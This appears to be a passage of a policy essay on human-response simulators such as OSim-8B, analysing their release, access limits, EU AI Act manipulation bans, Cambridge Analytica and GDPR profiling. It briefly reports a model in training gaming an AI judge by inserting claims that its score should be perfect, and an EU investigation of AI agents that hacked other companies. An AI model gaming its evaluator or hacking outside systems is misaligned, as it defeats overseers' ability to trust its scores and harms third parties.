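Its developers started from Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model that had not yet been trained to act as a helpful assistant. They continued its training on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, a stage they call midtraining. Many of the conversations came without information about the speakers, so the researchers generated descriptions of them, from which the model learned to connect what people say with who they are. They based each description on only the first 60% of the conversation so that it could not reveal how the conversation ended.

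After midtraining, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each of 23 tests of human simulation. They then trained the midtrained model on 58,702 of the specialists' best answers.

The midtraining ran on a single machine with eight H100 chips, the type that many AI companies used in 2024. A rough calculation shows how modest that is. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and the data came to about 10 billion tokens, so the total is

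6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations.

Eight H100s at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and finish the run in about 42 hours. Renting them at an assumed $3 per chip-hour would cost around $1,000. The actual run may have been less efficient, and the 23 specialists needed further training on a machine of the same size. A political consultancy could still afford to repeat the work, but it can download the result instead.

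OSim-8B nearly matched the large commercial models on average and was best or tied for best on 8 of the 23 tests. Newer models have since overtaken those commercial models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

| Test | OSim-8B | Best large model tested | Ordinary assistant of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 23 tests | 64.6 | 65.5 | 48.3 |
| Writing as a chatbot's user (UserLLM) | 90.1 | 72.1 | 46.0 |
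| Difficult social situations (Sotopia-Hard) | 49.2 | 32.4 | 27.7 |
| Answers in social science experiments (SocSci210) | 75.1 | 78.0 | 73.6 |

The last row is the closest to what a propagandist needs, a forecast of how people will answer a question after reading something. On that task, OSim-8B did only 1.5 points better than an ordinary assistant of the same size that was already free to download. Its large gains were in conversation. In a separate test, it played a shop or airline customer dealing with an AI agent and reacted almost as real customers do, scoring 93.2 where the humans scored 93.5. The release therefore gave more help to people who want to rehearse a sales call or a scam than to those who want to rank a hundred posts.

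The training also showed how a model can exploit a simulated judge. On a test of social skills, another language model scored the conversations, and the model in training learned to insert remarks that its relationship score should be perfect. The researchers detected this kind of cheating in roughly 20–25% of cases, and a penalty reduced the rate to nearly zero. A model trained to persuade OSim-8B could likewise learn tricks that fail on people.

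### A dual-use statement and a permissive licence

Zhou and colleagues say their model is dual-use, meaning that the same abilities can serve good and bad purposes. They list risks such as impersonation, tailored manipulative dialogue at scale, and the use of simulated users to make products more engaging at the expense of people's welfare. Their safeguards include research-oriented licensing, guidance on discouraged uses, a reminder to label output as synthetic, and the removal of conversations that contain personally identifying details.

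Only the last of these measures affects what a downloader can do. The others depend on the downloader's goodwill, and the developers applied them unevenly. In early June 2026, the developers' page for the midtrained version, cmu-lti's *osim-8b-mid*, described its intended use but listed no discouraged uses. Featherless' *OSim-8B*, a hosting company's listing for the finished model, gives its licence as MIT, a standard software licence that allows use for any purpose, including commercial use. If that is right, a firm that used OSim-8B to tune misleading advertisements might break consumer law without breaching the licence.

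Other people soon made their own copies. On 28 June, liminalstoat published *osim-4b-mlx-4bit*, a compressed version of the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model that takes up 2.1 GB and runs on an iPhone. It had only 36 downloads in a month, but it would still work if Carnegie Mellon took its own files down.

OdysSim's predecessors include Centaur and Be.FM. Centaur is an openly released model. According to Zhou and colleagues, its developers fine-tuned it on 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Be.FM is a family of models for predicting human decisions, built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Its page describes the models as open, but in June 2026 they were available only to people who filled in a request form, which is a restricted release by the definitions used here.

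### Does restriction matter once open models exist?

As with guardrails, a manipulator may be able to get around a restriction by using an open model. The Stanford results lend this argument some support. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on participants' answers. It then predicted answers to the survey better than their best agents built on Claude Opus 5.5.

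| Source of the answers | Match with the participant's original answers |
|---|---|
| Open-weight model, demographic facts only | 62.2% |
| Open-weight model, without fine-tuning | 69.0% |
| Best agents using Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.8% |
| Open-weight model, fine-tuned | 75.2% |
| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% |

This is good evidence that restricting access to the most capable models would do little to prevent this kind of simulation. It is weaker evidence against the Stanford rules, because those rules restrict data. The 13-point difference between 62.2% and 75.2% came from what participants had told the researchers in interviews and surveys. An outsider can download the Qwen model but does not have the transcripts. OSim-8B has the same limitation. It can simulate a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio, but it has no information about any particular nurse unless the user supplies it.

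Data on named individuals is thus scarcer than models, and an institution that has it can still guard it. It may not stay that scarce, because an agent can be nearly as accurate with less than a two-hour interview. In the first version of the Stanford study, the researchers randomly removed 80% of the interview, leaving about 24 minutes, and normalised accuracy fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. When they replaced the transcript with a bulleted summary of its facts, accuracy was 0.83. Someone who assembled a similar list from a person's social media posts and leaked records might do nearly as well, though the researchers did not test this.

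Large companies may not need interviews. Park told Sequoia Capital that Simile was discussing with its customers how to use the data those customers already hold responsibly and ethically, citing CVS and its 90 million customers. The polling company YouGov advertises AI twins of individual members, drawn from a panel of more than 30 million people. Park and colleagues point to work in which a model predicted people's later behaviour from a record of their everyday computer use, collected with their consent. The makers of operating systems, browsers and chatbots are well placed to collect such records. A lack of personal data therefore hinders an outsider far more than a consumer business with millions of accounts.

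Restricting the interview data probably does more to prevent fraud against individuals than mass political persuasion. Personal information did little to make the chatbots in the British experiments more persuasive, so a campaign aimed at millions of voters loses little without it. A fraudster targeting one person could lose more, because an agent built from that person's interview transcript could be used to test many telephone scripts before the call. It is unclear whether an agent that predicts someone's survey answers would also predict how they respond on the telephone, but interviewees still have good reason to want Stanford to restrict access to their transcripts.

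Licensed users can weaken a restriction without stealing anything, by recording a simulator's answers and training their own model to imitate them, a technique known as distillation. OdysSim's developers used it legitimately to merge their specialist models, and the merged model stayed close to the specialists on many of the tests. They used 58,702 examples, equivalent to about 56 questions for each of the 1,052 Stanford agents. An approved researcher could plausibly ask that many in an ordinary project, although a copy made from so few answers per person might be crude. Stanford's log would not record the copy's use, and a participant who withdrew could not remove it.

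Limiting the number of questions or returning only averages would slow such copying, but neither would restrain the organisation that runs the server. Stanford's team is bound by promises to its participants and answers to an ethics board. A company that recruits its own participants writes its own consent form and can question its agents as often as it likes.

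## The EU AI Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability

Guardrails and access rules depend on a developer's willingness to apply them, but a law can bind developers and their customers whether or not they agree to it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a short list of practices in Article 5. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) bans the harmful exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

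Neither ban mentions prediction, so a company can legally build a very accurate simulator. Whether a particular use of the simulator is legal depends on several loosely defined terms. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets them. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the terms mean.

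### The conditions for manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) has four conditions, and an authority has to establish all of them:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

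Under the guidelines, a plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the behaviour and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats this link as a fifth condition.

The bans cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it, and it is usually easy to show that a company has done one of these. A company places a system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether for money or free. Online access and downloads both count. A company puts a system into service when it supplies it for first use, including its own use. The European Commission reads "use" to include misuse that the supplier has forbidden. The Act calls the supplier the "provider" and anyone who uses the system professionally, under their own authority, the "deployer." Companies outside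 the EU are covered if the system's output is used inside it. When employees follow their company's procedures, the company is the deployer. It is less clear who the deployer is when an employee secretly uses the company's model for a private cause.

Subliminal techniques are ones people cannot consciously notice, such as an image that flashes past too quickly. They matter little for simulators that work with text. A purposefully manipulative technique undermines a person's free choice, typically by exploiting a cognitive bias or a psychological weakness. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. According to the European Commission, "purposefully" does not require human intent, so a system can fall under the ban because it picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or from reinforcement learning.

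That reading could cover a chatbot like the one in the British political experiments, where a reward model that had learned to favour persuasive replies made the chatbot's claims slightly less accurate. The provider could argue that the inaccuracies were incidental. Under the guidelines, that argument works for ordinary chatbot errors if the provider has warned users and built in suitable safeguards. It would be weaker if the provider had measured the loss of accuracy and kept the reward model anyway.

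Material distortion means that the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they otherwise would not have made. The European Commission draws on EU consumer law to interpret this. An authority assesses whether the technique is likely to have this effect on an average member of the targeted group, and does not have to prove that it changed anyone's decision. If the manipulation is highly personalised, the authority can consider the likely effect on a specific individual instead.

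The logs of a company's own simulator could supply some of the evidence. Suppose the simulator predicted that 8% of customers would accept an offer after a plain description and 14% after the message the company chose. The gap suggests that the message changes decisions, but a clearer explanation of a good offer could have the same effect. To distinguish manipulation from clearer explanation, the authority would have to find out whether customers understood what they were agreeing to. It could also use a simulator to check this.

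The phrase "objective or effect" means that either one is enough, so the ban can apply even if nobody had a bad intention. The objective can belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that leads some users to exercise excessively, without rest or water, until one has a heart attack. A marketing department that searched a thousand drafts for the one that would bring in the most applications could not defend itself by saying that nobody meant to mislead.

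Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Under the European Commission's guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on factors including how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Suppose a bank's chatbot hides a €90 annual fee on a credit card, and 100,000 customers sign up who would otherwise have declined. Together they pay €9 million a year. But the Commission also says that the effect on individuals must always be material and significant, and a €90 fee probably isn't for most of them. The ban therefore probably wouldn't cover the chatbot, even though it deceived customers and changed their decisions.

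The requirement of a causal link excludes harm from causes that the provider or deployer could not reasonably foresee or control, such as depression that begins with events in a user's private life. It also gives a company a better defence if it tested its system for manipulative effects and reduced them.

Lawful persuasion falls outside Article 5(1)(a). The European Commission's guidelines describe it as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to weigh the information for themselves. It can appeal to emotion as well as reason. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it, and a language app may use subliminal techniques on learners who have freely agreed to them. The guidelines also say that persuasion aligns the interests of both sides, but this is a poor test because an honest advertisement for an overpriced watch mainly serves the seller.

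### The conditions for exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) has the same requirements as Article 5(1)(a) for a covered act, a material distortion of behaviour, significant harm and a causal link. The authority must show that the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, instead of showing that it uses a prohibited technique. The authority does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

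Article 5(1)(b) covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but the third category is flexible. It includes extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, and the guidelines say it may also cover temporary situations such as unemployment or over-indebtedness. Loneliness and grievance do not count, because anyone can experience them. Panic about getting to a new job would not by itself qualify the car buyer for this protection. He would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which protects everyone but applies only if the AI system uses a forbidden technique.

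A simulator can complicate this condition because it can find vulnerable people even when the data doesn't label them as vulnerable. If a lender uses it to predict which customers will respond to a message about quick cash, it may identify people in debt by their postcodes and spending. The European Commission accepts that postcodes can be a proxy for poverty, but considers the model of someone's phone or the size of their city too loosely related to it. A system that disadvantages poor people by accident does not automatically exploit them. But a company may be exploiting them if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is likely, and does nothing to correct it.

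Under the guidelines, when both bans could apply, the dominant feature of the case determines which one does. A manipulative technique that would work on anyone falls under Article 5(1)(a), while one that targets pensioners because of their age falls under Article 5(1)(b).

### Fines

A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) notes that for small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A platform with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €7 billion, and a political consultancy with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence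 or national security purposes.

The European Commission concludes that the bans should be read narrowly because the fines are large and the violations interfere seriously with people's freedoms. A narrow reading helps the defence wherever the wording is unclear.

### Three uses of one simulator

Suppose a lender, a campaign group and a university laboratory all use the same simulator.

| Use | Condition that decides the case | Likely result |
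|---|---|---|
| A lender's chatbot consults it live to sell loans to people in debt | Significant harm | Banned if the loans leave borrowers much worse off |
| A campaign uses it offline to choose a leaflet that volunteers deliver | Whether the AI system "deploys" the technique | Disputed, but probably allowed if people wrote the leaflet |
| A laboratory measures which messages mislead | Distortion and harm | Allowed |

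A customer owes €8,000 on credit cards at 20% interest. At each turn, the lender's chatbot drafts 20 replies and sends the one that the simulator predicts will bring the customer closest to signing for a new loan. After a few turns, the chosen replies are mostly about debt collectors. The customer moves the debt to the new loan at 45%, which raises the yearly interest on the same balance from €1,600 to €3,600. An extra €2,000 a year is probably a significant harm to someone already in financial trouble.

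If the new loan had charged 12%, the same replies would have saved the customer €640 a year. The pressure would be just as objectionable, but neither ban would apply unless there was some other significant harm. Whether the bans apply therefore depends mainly on the loan, even though the simulator had more influence on the conversation than on the loan.

The lender would probably deny that it exploited anyone. It could say that it never gave the simulator information about debts and that anyone who wants a loan needs money. An authority could reply that the lender chose to market to people in debt and could see what the chatbot told them. The guidelines support this reply, since their examples include an algorithm that targets predatory financial products at people in poor areas. The lender could also point out that it disclosed the interest rate. That defence is stronger under Article 5(1)(a),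 which requires that a person's ability to make an informed decision be impaired, than under Article 5(1)(b), which has no such requirement.

The company that supplied the simulator may be liable too. The European Commission expects providers to forbid banned uses in their terms and to take proportionate measures against foreseeable misuse. A supplier that advertised its simulator as a way to get indebted customers to sign could not meet that standard, though a supplier of a general research tool probably could.

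In a hypothetical case, a group opposed to a vaccination programme has its staff write a hundred leaflets. It runs them through the simulator on an office computer, prints the one that scores best and sends volunteers to deliver it. The leaflet falsely suggests that the vaccine causes infertility. The group has used an AI system, the leaflet is deceptive, and people who believe it may refuse the vaccine and fall ill. Article 5(1)(a) also counts harm to others, such as the people they infect. It is uncertain whether the AI system or the volunteers deployed the deceptive technique.

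The narrow reading follows the wording of the law, which bans the use of a system that deploys a technique. This system only helped people choose a technique that they then deployed themselves, and no reader interacted with it. Defence lawyers could add that a penal provision should not be read broadly, and that the Commission itself prefers a narrow interpretation.

The broad reading relies on the purpose of the ban, which would be easy to evade if having a person press "send" were enough. The guidelines give this reading some support. They say that "use" can include building a system into an organisation's own processes, and that the ban may cover deceptive AI-generated content as well as chatbots. People can distribute such content, but this argument is strongest when the AI wrote it. Here the staff wrote the leaflet and the simulator only ranked it, which is further from anything in the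 guidelines. A court would probably find that the group had not broken Article 5(1)(a), but no court has ruled on the point, so it is hard to be confident.

Article 5(1)(b) might be easier to apply, because its verb is "exploits". In the Commission's example about poor areas, the algorithm only has to choose whom to target and does not have to write or deliver the advertisements. If the group chose its leaflet because the simulator predicted that it would frighten people over 80, an authority could argue that the system had exploited their age, regardless of who delivered the leaflet.

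Showing harm would be a second obstacle to applying the ban if the leaflet were about an election. Voting for a different candidate is not a physical, psychological or financial injury, and the European Commission mentions wider harm to society mainly as something that can accompany those injuries. A separate EU regulation on political advertising restricts targeting and profiling for online advertisements, so those restrictions would not stop a campaign from using a simulator to pick one paper leaflet for every household.

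A university team runs the same hundred leaflets through the simulator and records which would leave readers with false beliefs. No real reader sees them, so the system doesn't distort anyone's behaviour or harm anyone. If the team showed some of the leaflets to volunteers and corrected the false claims afterwards, significant harm would still be unlikely. The guidelines similarly permit the deception in simulated phishing emails, which train employees to spot real ones. The Act also has a research exemption, but the team would hardly need it.

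Lawyers could disagree about whether the bans apply when the team shares its work. Publishing the ranking does not supply anyone with an AI system, even if a propagandist reads it. Releasing the simulator might count as supplying one if the release is a commercial activity, and the Act's exemption for open-source software does not cover banned practices. But downloading a simulator does not in itself deploy a manipulative technique or exploit anyone. An authority would have to argue that harmful use was reasonably likely and that the laboratory should have prevented it, so Article 5 would probably not have stopped the release of OdysSim.

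### Is the harm threshold too high?

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the bans set a high threshold with "highly subjective elements". For example, it doubts that authorities will find it easy to judge influence on people's values and opinions. It also argues that significant harm is a narrower idea than the GDPR's significant effect, and that automated profiling for political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm.

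The threshold can reasonably be defended. Without it, the ban could cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking, which the European Commission gives as an example of a permissible system. Other laws also deal with lesser harms. EU consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, and the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. The threshold is also somewhat flexible, because likely harm is enough and a smaller harm can be significant if it falls on a child.

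This defence works well for the bank that hides a €90 fee, because consumer law already covers it, but badly for the leaflets, because a campaign group that sells nothing is generally not a trader and a letterbox is not an online platform. The threshold also poorly suits simulators, which are best at producing small changes in large numbers of people. By the earlier estimate, choosing the best of 100 messages instead of a random one might move an extra 1.25% of readers, or about 1,250 people among 100,000 households with one reader each. Even if they all refused a vaccine, only a few might become seriously ill, and nobody could identify who had refused because of the leaflet. An authority would have to argue from probabilities. The guidelines leave room for that, but it would be an unusual first case to bring.

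### A ban that names an output

The EU has since added bans that avoid these difficulties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. It also banned systems that make or alter realistic intimate pictures, videos or recordings of someone who can be identified and has not explicitly agreed to it. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and carry the same maximum fines as the older ones.

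The authority does not have to prove a manipulative technique, a distorted decision or significant harm. The legislators decided in advance that such material is abusive, and the law specifies what it looks like. It applies differently to providers and deployers:

| | Manipulation ban | Intimate-image ban |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority must identify | A technique, its influence on behaviour and the resulting harm | A type of image, video or audio, and the lack of consent |
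| When a provider breaks it | It supplies a system that meets all the conditions | The system is intended to make such material, or foreseeably can and lacks adequate safeguards |
| When a deployer breaks it | Its use has the objective or effect of distorting behaviour and meets the other conditions | It uses the system for the purpose of making such material |
| Proof of significant harm | Required, or its reasonable likelihood | Not required |

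A provider may not supply a system intended to make such material. The provider of any other system breaks the ban only if the system lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes. Safeguards can include refusal training, filters and abuse detection. A provider can still develop a model that is technically able to produce the material. The ban on child abuse material also allows legitimate testing of whether a system complies.

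A ban is easier to start enforcing when it names the banned output. On the first day of the ban on nudification apps, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. An app store can look for apps that undress people in photographs, but it would have much more trouble finding apps that manipulate people, since they may look like ordinary shopping assistants.

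### Could the law ban simulators in the same way?

A bank could use a forecast of whether a letter will mislead customers to correct the letter, or to choose one that misleads them. A ban on forecasting false beliefs would therefore also stop banks from checking their letters this way. The ban on fake intimate images made without consent does not have this problem, because such images have few protective uses beyond testing and medical emergencies.

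Legislators could copy the rule for deployers and forbid anyone from using a simulator to choose a message because it misleads. This would cover the anti-vaccine leaflet regardless of who delivered it and whether anyone fell ill, and it would not restrict the laboratory. But it would not cover the marketing department that searched only for the message that drew the most applications, because its purpose was to sell cards. Proving purpose would also require emails or logs, which a campaign using a downloaded model may not keep.

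Copying the rule for providers would mean requiring safeguards wherever it is foreseeable that a system could identify the most misleading messages. For hosted models, this would make the second-order guardrails that Ashokkumar and colleagues proposed a legal duty. For open models, it could amount to a ban on release, since users can remove the safeguards. Such a ban would be hard to limit to specialised simulators, because one of them, OSim-8B, did only slightly better than an ordinary assistant of the same size at forecasting answers in social science experiments.

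A more promising approach would be to ban a particular arrangement of systems. For example, the law could forbid a chatbot that sells credit from choosing its replies by their predicted effect on the customer's willingness to sign. An inspector could find this arrangement in the code without proving harm, and the bank could still use a simulator of customer responses to check its letters. The ban would also have to cover training, because otherwise the bank could train the chatbot against the simulator and then switch the simulator off before any customer used the chatbot.

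Even this rule would prohibit some useful tools, such as a chatbot that uses the same method to move people from expensive loans to cheaper ones. That loss seems acceptable in consumer credit, where the lender can still explain the cheaper loan plainly. It would be harder to accept in public health, where officials may have good reasons to choose the most effective message. Legislators would therefore have to introduce such a ban one sector at a time. Political campaigning would be among the hardest sectors, because the law would regulate how people choose their political arguments.

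### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have announced a fine or a prohibition order under either ban by early December 2026. One reason is that enforcement started late. The bans applied from February 2025, but the European Commission noted in a May 2026 review that the rules for enforcing them would apply only from 2 August 2026. Member states were also slow to appoint the responsible authorities, which they were due to do by August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries for 27 countries.

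Denmark was among the first countries to act. Its digital government agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first round of supervision of prohibited AI practices (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*). The sectors included telemarketing, where manipulative sales systems would be an obvious concern, although Article 5 also bans other practices a call centre might use, such as inferring employees' emotions.

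The best-known investigation concerns hacking, not manipulation or the exploitation of vulnerability. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Euronews first reported the investigation in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

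Responsibility for future cases is divided between the AI Office and national authorities. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A lender that builds its chatbot on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority, which can order it to correct or withdraw the system. Anyone can complain to these authorities, but a borrower has little reason to, because they see only one polite reply at each turn and not the 19 that the chatbot rejected or the scores it used to choose.

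The bans are therefore most likely to restrain licensed users that have customers and assets in the EU, and whose lawyers read the guidelines before a product launches. The bans also apply to an anonymous outsider with a downloaded model if the messages reach people in the EU, but an authority would first have to find the outsider. If an employee misuses a model within the company's procedures, the company can be fined, so it has a reason to supervise its staff. The bans also bind a developer that supplies a simulator or puts one into service for its own use, but the developer holds most of the evidence an authority would need.

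## Cambridge Analytica and the GDPR's rules on profiling

An authority enforcing the AI Act's bans on manipulation has to show significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. Data protection law applies as soon as an organisation collects or uses information about identifiable people, whether or not any harm follows. The EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, the same month that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy. The company had used data about tens of millions of Facebook users to predict their personalities for election campaigns.

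### From Facebook likes to personality scores

*Opinion of the Commission*, a 2019 decision of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) written by Commissioner Noah Phillips, explains how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica got its data. The company did not contest the case, so the FTC accepted its own staff's account of the facts without a hearing.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge had found that the Facebook pages a person "liked" could predict their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, five traits that psychologists commonly measure. Cambridge Analytica wanted to score American voters on these traits. In June 2014 its British affiliate, SCL Elections, signed a contract with a company run by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university. Kogan was an appealing partner because he already had a Facebook app. Facebook had just stopped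 new apps from collecting data about their users' friends, but it let existing apps continue for another year.

The project had five steps:

1. A survey company paid some 250,000 to 270,000 Americans a few dollars each to answer questions and let the app read their Facebook profiles.
2. The app also downloaded the names, birth dates, locations and likes of 50 to 65 million of their friends.
3. Kogan trained an algorithm on the participants' answers and likes until it could predict the answers from the likes alone.
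4. He applied the algorithm to the friends, who had not answered any questions.
5. His company matched the scores to voter records and sent them to SCL.

The algorithm did not need to be complicated. A simple version would be a weighted sum,

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … ,

where each *x* is 1 if the person likes a particular page and 0 if not, and the *b*s are weights learned from the participants. If the starting score for openness is 50, a museum's page adds 3 and a hunting magazine's page subtracts 2, then someone who likes both scores 51. Kogan generally wanted at least ten likes before he trusted a score. Cambridge Analytica and SCL paid more than $500,000 for the project, which gave them data on at least 30 million identifiable Americans.

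At first, half the survey participants refused to share their Facebook data. The app then added a promise that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information", but it still collected each participant's Facebook user ID, which can be used to find their profile. The FTC found the promise deceptive. The app also collected data about participants' friends without asking them.

### Little evidence that the targeting worked

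The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents to reconstruct SCL's methods. In its final letter to Parliament on the case, the ICO (2020) reported that SCL had used mostly standard methods and free software. SCL combined Kogan's data with voter files and commercial data, and predicted each person's partisanship from likes for pages such as "gay rights", "the Bible" and "National Rifle Association". It then grouped similar people so that campaigns could target them with advertisements.

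The predictions had some success with people whose data was used to train the models, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of SCL's staff doubted the predictions and worried about the company's public claims. The company claimed in its marketing to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration.

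Investigators suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data in the 2016 US presidential election, but could not determine which campaign used which data. They found that SCL had not worked on Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership beyond some initial enquiries, and Kogan had given it data on American voters only. Phillips records that Cambridge Analytica told Kogan its clients were very pleased. That is weak evidence that the advertisements changed votes, since the clients didn't know how people would have voted without them.

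A manipulator who has a personality score also still has to guess which message will move an anxious voter. A human-response simulator predicts the response to each message directly. Even with a simulator, knowing more about each person may add little, as the British chatbot experiments suggested. Regulators established that Cambridge Analytica had misused people's data, but nobody has shown that it changed many votes, so a law that required proof of manipulation would probably have failed in this case.

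### Penalties and deleted models

| Who | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Facebook | £500,000 fine from the ICO; $5 billion penalty in a settlement with the FTC, for deceiving users about their control over their data |
| SCL Elections | £18,000 fine for ignoring an ICO enforcement notice |
| Alexander Nix, who ran both companies | Seven-year ban from serving as a company director in the UK |
| Cambridge Analytica | FTC order to delete the data and everything derived from it |
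| Kogan and Nix | The same duty to delete, under a settlement with the FTC |

The ICO's fine on Facebook was the maximum under the British law that applied at the time. Under the GDPR, the maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Facebook, which had revenue of about $56 billion in 2018, the maximum would have been about $2.2 billion.

The deletion orders are more relevant to AI. The FTC required Cambridge Analytica to destroy any algorithms or equations derived even partly from the app's data, and forbade it to benefit from them. Otherwise, the company could have deleted every Facebook profile, kept the weights in Kogan's formula, and used them to score any voter whose likes it obtained elsewhere. The Benton Institute's *FTC Grants Final Approval to Settlement with Former Cambridge Analytica CEO* summarises the matching terms for Kogan and Nix.

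The deletion orders came years after the data was copied. Facebook had demanded deletion in December 2015, and Nix signed a certificate in April 2017 stating that SCL had destroyed everything. According to the ICO, staff were still unsure later how well the deletion had worked. Kogan's company had also shared data with another firm and two universities, and investigators found some of it in personal Gmail accounts. When the FTC issued its decision, other people still had the data or models built from it. A regulator can enforce deletion only against holders it can find, and employees with private copies are among the hardest to find.

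### The same project under the GDPR

A consultancy in Dublin that repeated the project today with European voters would be a data controller, the GDPR's term for an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Scoring the voters would be profiling, which Article 4 defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. The definition explicitly includes predicting someone's preferences, interests or behaviour, so using a simulator to forecast how a named customer will respond to a letter is also profiling. The GDPR allows profiling but sets conditions on it.

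The consultancy would first need one of the GDPR's six legal bases. The participants' consent would be invalid because it rested on a false promise, and they could not consent for their friends. The consultancy might therefore claim a legitimate interest. That interest would have to be lawful and real, there could be no less intrusive way to pursue it, and it would have to outweigh the rights of the people concerned. A campaign can have a legitimate interest in understanding voters, but it could learn a lot from a survey of volunteers. People who once liked a film's page would not expect that like to become part of a political profile when an acquaintance filled in a paid questionnaire.

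The purpose limitation rule in Article 5 would be another obstacle, because it requires organisations to collect data for specified purposes and bars them from using it for incompatible ones. Article 6(4) lists the factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible: its link to the original purpose, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person, and any safeguards. People use Facebook to keep in touch with friends, so nearly all of these factors would weigh against selling predictions of their politics.

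Article 9 is stricter about special-category data, which includes political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. It forbids using such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person having clearly made the information public. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the ban applies even if the sensitive information is wrong. Cambridge Analytica therefore could not defend itself by arguing that it predicted people's politics poorly. The court also held that when an organisation collects a data set whose items it cannot separate, the ban covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive.

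Article 21 also gives people a right to object, and a company must stop profiling them for direct marketing if they do. If the profiling has another purpose and relies on a legitimate interest, the company can continue only if it shows compelling grounds. This right is of little use to people who don't know about the profile, so Article 14 requires a company that gets data from someone else to tell the people concerned, normally within a month. Under that rule, the consultancy would have had to write to tens of millions of friends, many of whom would have objected.

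Finally, Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk, including large-scale use of special-category data. The company has to describe its plan, the risks and its safeguards. But the company writes the assessment itself, and Cambridge Analytica's managers could not have been relied on to do that honestly. The company also does not have to publish the assessment, and has to consult the regulator only if it concludes that a high risk would remain.

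### When a prediction counts as a decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The exceptions are for explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and laws that authorise one. In *SCHUFA Holding*, on 7 December 2023, the EU Court ruled that a prediction can count as a decision under the article even if someone else decides what to do with it.

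SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score, arguing that it had only supplied information and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. In this case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the person could not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would not be the decision-maker and the bank would not know how the score worked.

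The judgment matters for a company that sells simulations of individual customers. Suppose an insurer sends the company a list of applicants, asks how each would respond to a request to check their claims, and automatically rejects those who the simulation predicts would lie. The simulation company would probably be making automated decisions about the applicants, even if its contract leaves the decision to the insurer. This would be less clear if an employee reviewed each case and often disagreed with the prediction.

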